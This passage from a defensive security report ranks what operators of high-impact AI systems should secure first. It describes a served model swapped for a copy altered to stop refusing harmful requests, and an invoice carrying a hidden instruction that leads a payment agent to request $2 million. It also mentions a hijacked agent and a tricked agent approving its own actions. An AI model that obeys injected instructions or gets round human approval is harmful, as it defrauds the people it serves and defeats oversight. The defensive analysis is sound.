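Scans find open databases and missing logins much more easily than susceptibility to prompt injection, so they make ordinary lapses look more common relative to AI-specific attacks. Tampering with a model can also be hard to notice, which has the same effect. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes an intruder who replaced one of the models the company served with a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The copy answered customers for just over two days. It performed as well as the original on two standard tests of ability, but it refused only one of 100 harmful requests in a test where the original refused 98. A customer who asked only ordinary questions would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

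The notice is also hard to find because the page is marked to be left out of search results, though this may just be the company's usual setting for such notices. Prime Intellect says it contacted every affected customer, but a database that relies on news reports and web searches could easily miss the case.

Cases like this would mostly add to the mixed category. An intruder who can replace a model already has access to the server, possibly through a stolen key. So the records are probably worse at showing what intruders do to models than how they first get in. Injected text is a partial exception, since the entry point may be an email that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the model did with it. This could partly explain the low count that OWASP attributes to good defences.

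Researchers and journalists prefer new kinds of attack, which makes AI-specific attacks look more common than they are. EchoLeak and the Comet flaws became well known although neither had a confirmed victim, while open storage folders get little coverage. Rewards for reporting flaws seem to add only a little to this bias. Of the 33 programmes Piao and colleagues found with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

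When companies withhold the cause of a breach, it is harder to tell whether the records undercount ordinary lapses or novel exploits. A default password is more embarrassing than an attack nobody had seen before, so a company has more reason to be vague about an ordinary lapse. But a company that sells AI agents may be just as reluctant to admit that a stranger's email could control one. Embarrassment over an ordinary lapse is probably the more common motive, because most companies that use AI don't sell it. If so, ordinary lapses make up a larger share of the breaches with no published cause than of those with one.

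These biases skew the counts in opposite directions, and nobody has measured any of them well enough to correct for them. More incident reports wouldn't help much if they still left out the entry point. Regulators could ask every company that reports a breach how the intruder first got in, then publish the totals without naming anyone. California's yearly summary under SB 53 will leave out names, but the law covers too few breaches to produce a useful count.

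## What should operators of high-impact AI systems secure first?

An AI system is high-impact if its failure could do serious harm, however simple its model is. The housing association's repairs assistant isn't high-impact, but it would be if the association let it shut off the gas to a block of flats. Most high-impact systems are used in health care, government, finance or infrastructure. Companies that hold the most capable models also count as high-impact operators, because a thief could use a stolen copy for things its maker wouldn't allow.

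Operators of these systems can't set their priorities solely from a ranking of the most frequent causes, such as IBM's, because the most common kind of breach may not be the one that would do the most harm.

### When a rare attack matters more than a common one

Risk managers often compare dangers by expected loss, which is the chance of an event in a year multiplied by its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a 10% chance each year of a breach through an ordinary lapse, and that it would cost $5 million, close to the average for all breaches in IBM's study. The expected loss is 0.10 × $5 million, or $0.5 million a year.

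Suppose also that an AI-specific attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost D. Its expected annual loss is 0.01 × D, which exceeds $0.5 million when D is more than $50 million. An attack that is ten times less likely has to cost ten times as much to have the same expected loss.

The housing association is very unlikely to lose $50 million through its repairs assistant. A bank whose agent makes payments could lose that much, as could the operator of a system that controls part of a power grid or decides benefit claims for a whole country. A hospital's AI system that recommended wrong doses to thousands of patients might do far more than $50 million of harm, though much of it would not appear in the hospital's accounts. The developer of a leading model may have spent more than $50 million on training alone.

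The example omits that ordinary lapses can be just as disastrous in high-impact systems, so high stakes strengthen the case for ordinary security too. An intruder who gets into the bank's system with a stolen password may be able to make the same payments as one who fools the model. If one in twenty ordinary intruders did a further $100 million of damage, the expected loss from ordinary lapses would rise by $0.5 million a year (0.10 × 0.05 × $100 million).

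The best use of money also depends on how well each defence works. If the AI-specific attack costs the operator $100 million, its expected loss is $1 million a year, twice that of the ordinary breaches in the original example. But a filter that stops one such attack in ten saves $100,000 a year, while login checks that halve ordinary breaches save $250,000.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real systems, so an operator has to guess them. Expected loss is also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A hospital, for example, may reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of killing patients.

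### An order of work

The following order starts with the weaknesses behind most of the well-documented breaches and ends with the controls that depend on the earlier steps.

| Step | What the operator does | A failure it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists every AI tool, model, agent and key, and names an owner for each | Paradox.ai's forgotten test account at McHire |
| 2. Logins and authorisation | Requires a login at every interface that isn't meant for the public, and checks what each user may see | The endpoint that let CodeWall into Lilli without a login |
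| 3. Keys | Replaces default keys and passwords, and makes other keys expire quickly | The LiteLLM gateways that accepted "sk-1234" |
| 4. Suppliers | Limits what each supplier receives, keeps and can reach | The loss of Notion's chats through Fireworks |
| 5. Patching | Fixes known flaws, beginning with those that attackers already use | Thefts from servers with a year-old flaw in React |
| 6. System prompts | Restricts who can change them, logs every change and keeps old versions | An unnoticed change to the instructions of an assistant like Lilli |
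| 7. Agents | Gives each agent only the permissions its job needs, and has a person approve irreversible actions | The hijacking of Cline's issue-sorting agent |

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by a security company with more than 625,000 customers, also recommends starting with an inventory. It should show which credentials each AI tool can reach and what the tool needs to connect to. A company needs this inventory because it can't restrict connections it doesn't know about. Before the April 2026 breach at Vercel, for example, an employee had signed up for an AI productivity tool, Context.ai, with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Intruders who compromised Context.ai got the tokens that came with those permissions and used them to enter Vercel's internal systems.

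Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, recommends that customers of the cloud security company Orca follow a different order, patching and replacing exposed keys in the first 30 days and making an inventory of agents in the next two months. The two orders are mostly compatible, since an operator should close a gateway it already knows is open without waiting for the inventory, but needs the inventory to find the others.

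In Orca's data from more than 1,200 organisations, 29.5% of those that used AI had stored at least one AI key insecurely. Woo also reports that 99.9% of alerts about AI software flaws with an available fix remained unpatched. That figure may exaggerate the neglect. An alert normally closes once somebody installs the fix, so if Orca counted only open alerts, nearly all of them would be unpatched however diligent its customers were.

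Short-lived keys are useful because a thief often needs time to sell a key, and one that expires within an hour may stop working before anyone buys it. Sophos also advises operators to keep keys away from agents. A separate program can hold the key, make the request on the agent's behalf and return only the result. An agent that never sees a key can't reveal it to an attacker or leave it in a recording like the ones stolen from Cursor.

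Sophos recommends logging the prompts that people and programs send to models, since they can show attempted injections and unexpected behaviour by agents. But a complete log also holds confidential text, and the Notion breach shows that such text can be exposed. A hospital that logs prompts should restrict access to the log as tightly as access to patients' records, and delete entries once they are no longer useful.

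An operator that already runs an agent with broad permissions should narrow them immediately, even though agents come last in the table. Switching off a permission can be very quick, as it was at Cline, but building a safe agent takes much longer. When Sophos' testers let the agent OpenClaw attack an internal network, they spent more time building safety boundaries than running the test. The agent did cut one part of the job from three days to three hours and produced 23 useful findings.

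Human approval also has to work when someone has tricked the agent. An agent that can click buttons might click "OK" itself, so Sophos recommends putting approval in a separate system and requiring cryptographic proof that a person gave it. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, which is a good reason to reserve approval for irreversible actions.

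### Designing for a model that someone will fool

ReversingLabs reports that the leaders of OWASP's project on language models have a general rule for these last controls. Developers should stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone does manipulate it. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Steve Wilson calls for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. For example, a limit on payments is enforceable if it is set in the payment software, but not if it is only written in the system prompt, because the model may ignore it there.

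Suppose a bank's agent reads invoices and prepares payments. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay $2 million into a new account, and the agent requests the payment. The payment software accepts the agent's requests only if the amount is under $10,000 and the bank has already approved the supplier. It sends all other requests to an employee, who sees the real amount and account number instead of the agent's summary. The attacker gets no money unless the employee mistakenly approves the payment.

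An operator can start by listing the outcomes it can't accept, then put a check before each one that works regardless of what the model writes. These checks limit the harm a model with excessive permissions can do. Excessive agency rose to third place in OWASP's 2026 list, and both the practitioners' vote and the incident records supported its high ranking.

The rule is harder to follow when, as with Bunq's assistant, the model's answer can itself cause harm. If an assistant summarises patients' notes, for example, a doctor may rely on a false summary. The hospital can use conventional software to reject any dose above a safe maximum and to show the original note beside the summary. But software can't easily detect an allergy that the summary left out. If doctors have no time to read the originals, the hospital has no dependable check, and it should probably not use the assistant for decisions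 about treatment.

### How the order compares with official guidance

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a US alert dated 30 November, supports much of the order. CISA tells organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, patch promptly, use logins that resist phishing and give every account the fewest permissions it needs. It also recommends measures that the seven steps leave out: dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and sending logs to a separate system where an intruder can't alter them.

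Operators should also rehearse their response to a break-in and decide in advance who may isolate a system, especially a high-impact one. If an intruder gets into a hospital's AI system overnight, somebody on duty needs the authority to turn it off, and the staff need to know how to work without it. The alert is about attackers who use AI, so it doesn't cover an operator's own system prompts. The FBI announced a six-step programme called Countershift the day after the alert, according to Zurier (2026) in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. One of its aims is to get organisations to report possible intrusions sooner.

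NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) groups security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The inventory belongs under "identify". NIST advises organisations to work on all six at the same time, which is another reason not to follow the seven steps strictly in order. In December 2025, NIST published a draft that applies the framework to AI, covering how to protect AI systems and how to defend against attackers who use AI.

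The British government published a code of practice for AI security in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI has since turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard has 13 principles but doesn't rank them by priority. They include tracking assets, securing infrastructure and suppliers, documenting prompts, installing updates and monitoring how the system behaves.

European guidance gives AI-specific attacks more attention than the seven steps do. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. An operator that trains its own model on data from outsiders should therefore check that data before training, even though no known break-in has relied on poisoning. The official documents largely agree on what belongs on the list, but its order is based on the breaches described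 in earlier sections and on judgement.

### How automated attackers change the timing

CISA's alert concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which language models carry out stages of an attack. One is ARTEX, which an intruder used to check stolen keys in Dragos's decoy experiment. According to CISA, these programs let an attacker work faster, try more organisations and explore more ways into each one, but they don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

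Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. These incidents show that attackers with AI tools target high-impact organisations, but they don't show that the attackers broke into those organisations' AI systems.

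The React2Keys campaign shows the change in speed more clearly. It exploited React2Shell, the severe flaw in React that also appeared in Google's cloud figures. The flaw became public on 3 December 2025 with a patch available the same day, and a working exploit was public within 30 hours of the patch, according to Jones's *React2Shell Reflections* (2026). The main run of React2Keys came more than eleven months later, from 9 to 19 November 2026, and still found many unpatched servers (ThreatRoundup, *React2Keys*, 2026). CloudSEK, the security company that uncovered the campaign, reports in its own *React2Keys* that more than 50,000 credentials were stolen from over 19,000 victims. The victims appear to be servers, which CloudSEK links to more than 400 organisations.

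IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes an attacker whose software checked public logs of new website certificates every three minutes. It picked out sites built with Next.js, a toolkit based on React, and sent each a single request. The request made vulnerable servers run the attacker's code, which collected passwords and keys. The software then estimated what each credential was worth and tested the most valuable first. It tried AI keys with about ten model providers, ran models at victims' expense and used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims.

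The campaign began with an ordinary security lapse and led to LLMjacking. CloudSEK calls it AI-powered, but it isn't clear how much the AI contributed, because checking a log and sending a fixed request don't require a language model. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) gives better evidence of AI's role in an earlier campaign against the same flaw, in which an attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw to support and organise the work, scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* reports another automated campaign that compromised at least 766 machines. These totals don't prove that AI made React2Keys twenty times as effective, since the researchers measured different attackers over different periods.

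One practical lesson from React2Keys is that a new server needs its login, patches and own keys before it goes online, because it may attract an attack within minutes. The common habit of testing a gateway with an example key and securing it later is therefore unsafe. The campaign's victims also had most of a year to install the patch, so their problem was more that some servers were never patched than that patching was slow. An inventory would have helped them find those servers.

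Patching after a break-in isn't enough. The login key the attacker added to compromised servers still works after the update, and the stolen credentials work until someone replaces them. An operator has to remove the added key and replace every credential the server could read. But automation gains an attacker little when nearly every target has already fixed the flaws. The same attacker scanned 2,939 WordPress sites for a different set of flaws and found only four vulnerable.

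Sophos also found in its own investigations that AI mostly speeds up familiar operations. In one case from May 2026, an attacker had about a dozen AI agents writing malware and testing it against security products inside a customer's network. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did weeks of one person's work in days. The same attacker later deployed ransomware. Sophos describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent", and warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace, so nobody can count how many attacks involve it.

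Even the shortest deadlines for fixing flaws may be too long for some of them. In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, partly because AI was shortening the time before attackers exploited them. But Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within 36 hours and targeted the databases that hold model providers' keys, so an agency could meet the deadline and still lose its keys. Taking the gateway off the public internet would protect the keys better, because most attackers couldn't then reach the flaw.

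AI can also help attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step, such as a phone code, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The flaw was previously unknown but of a familiar kind, an exception to the login check that a programmer had written into the software. Attackers would still have needed a valid password. Google says it may have prevented the planned mass attack.

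### Which flaws to fix first

AI has also increased the number of flaws defenders have to deal with. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws. In 2025, when there were fewer than half as many flaws, the same rate would have meant under 700. The number of exploited flaws would therefore more than double even though the percentage stayed the same. The real number may be higher, because some exploitation goes unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

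Even so, a list of 1,400 flaws is far more manageable than one of 100,000, and most operators run only a fraction of the affected products. They should begin with flaws that attackers are known to use and that outsiders can reach. ThreatRoundup notes that CISA had listed React2Shell as exploited since December 2025. An operator that patched only the flaws on CISA's list would have blocked React2Keys' main method of entry.

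Woo reports a much higher figure, with 50.1% of Orca's alerts about AI software concerning flaws that have a public exploit, up from 0.2% in Orca's 2024 report. This is consistent with VulnCheck, because a public exploit is code that somebody could use, whether or not anyone has. A public exploit is a good reason to fix a flaw sooner, especially now that an AI agent can try out published exploits with little effort.

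Some flaws have no patch to install. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Until the maintainers release patches, operators can protect themselves only by limiting who can reach the software and what an intruder could do from there.

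### Ordinary security first, or AI-specific defence now?

The case for putting ordinary security first is that intruders can mostly get in through ordinary lapses, and spending on a better injection detector does little to protect an operator whose database is open. Leading AI companies make ordinary mistakes too. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in a public software package, according to Sophos. Anthropic said the leak exposed no customer data. A state that wants an AI company's secrets will presumably try leaked files and stolen passwords before it attempts a difficult attack on the model.

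People who want immediate funding for AI-specific defence argue that past breaches are the wrong evidence for deciding what to secure first. Most known intruders were criminals seeking money or researchers looking for flaws. The operator of a power grid or a leading model also has to worry about foreign intelligence services, which are more patient and don't publish their methods. If ordinary security improves, these services can attack the model instead. Defences against such attacks could take years to develop, and prompt injection still has no complete fix. Meanwhile, attackers' tools are improving. Sophos cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI's ability to carry out attacks without human help improved about sixfold in 18 months.

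Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different organisations. A hospital can't invent a model that reliably separates instructions from data, but it can close its open interfaces, limit what its agents can do, and refuse to use AI where a manipulated model could kill someone. Governments and the companies that develop leading models can pay for research into such a model, and they should start before serious attacks make the need obvious. It would be a mistake for a hospital to spend its patching money on an AI-specific product, or for a laboratory to postpone the research because hospitals have more urgent problems.

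### Protecting model weights from states

Model weights are the clearest case for preparing years ahead, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels. Each is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
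|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

The study identified 38 ways to steal weights, most of them conventional, such as exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee or getting into the building. Its main recommendations are also conventional, though very demanding. It advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, cut the number of people with access and guard against insiders. Much of what a laboratory needs against states is therefore ordinary security done to a very high standard, which narrows the difference between the two positions.

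Because model weights are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. An intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries 1,000 megabytes a second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit still leaves room for the model's answers, because text takes up very little space.

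Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind, among more than 100 security controls, when it activated its ASL-3 protections. It intended the protections to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated ones, including states that target the company specifically. That goal is probably closest to SL3, though the two scales don't match exactly. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were recommendations for the industry and don't show what level Google had reached.

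No lab seems to have claimed to meet SL5. The RAND study concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited that conclusion to illustrate that one company might be unable to provide some protections alone. A developer that expects to need SL5 within a few years can't wait for a theft to justify the cost, because the thief would already have the weights.
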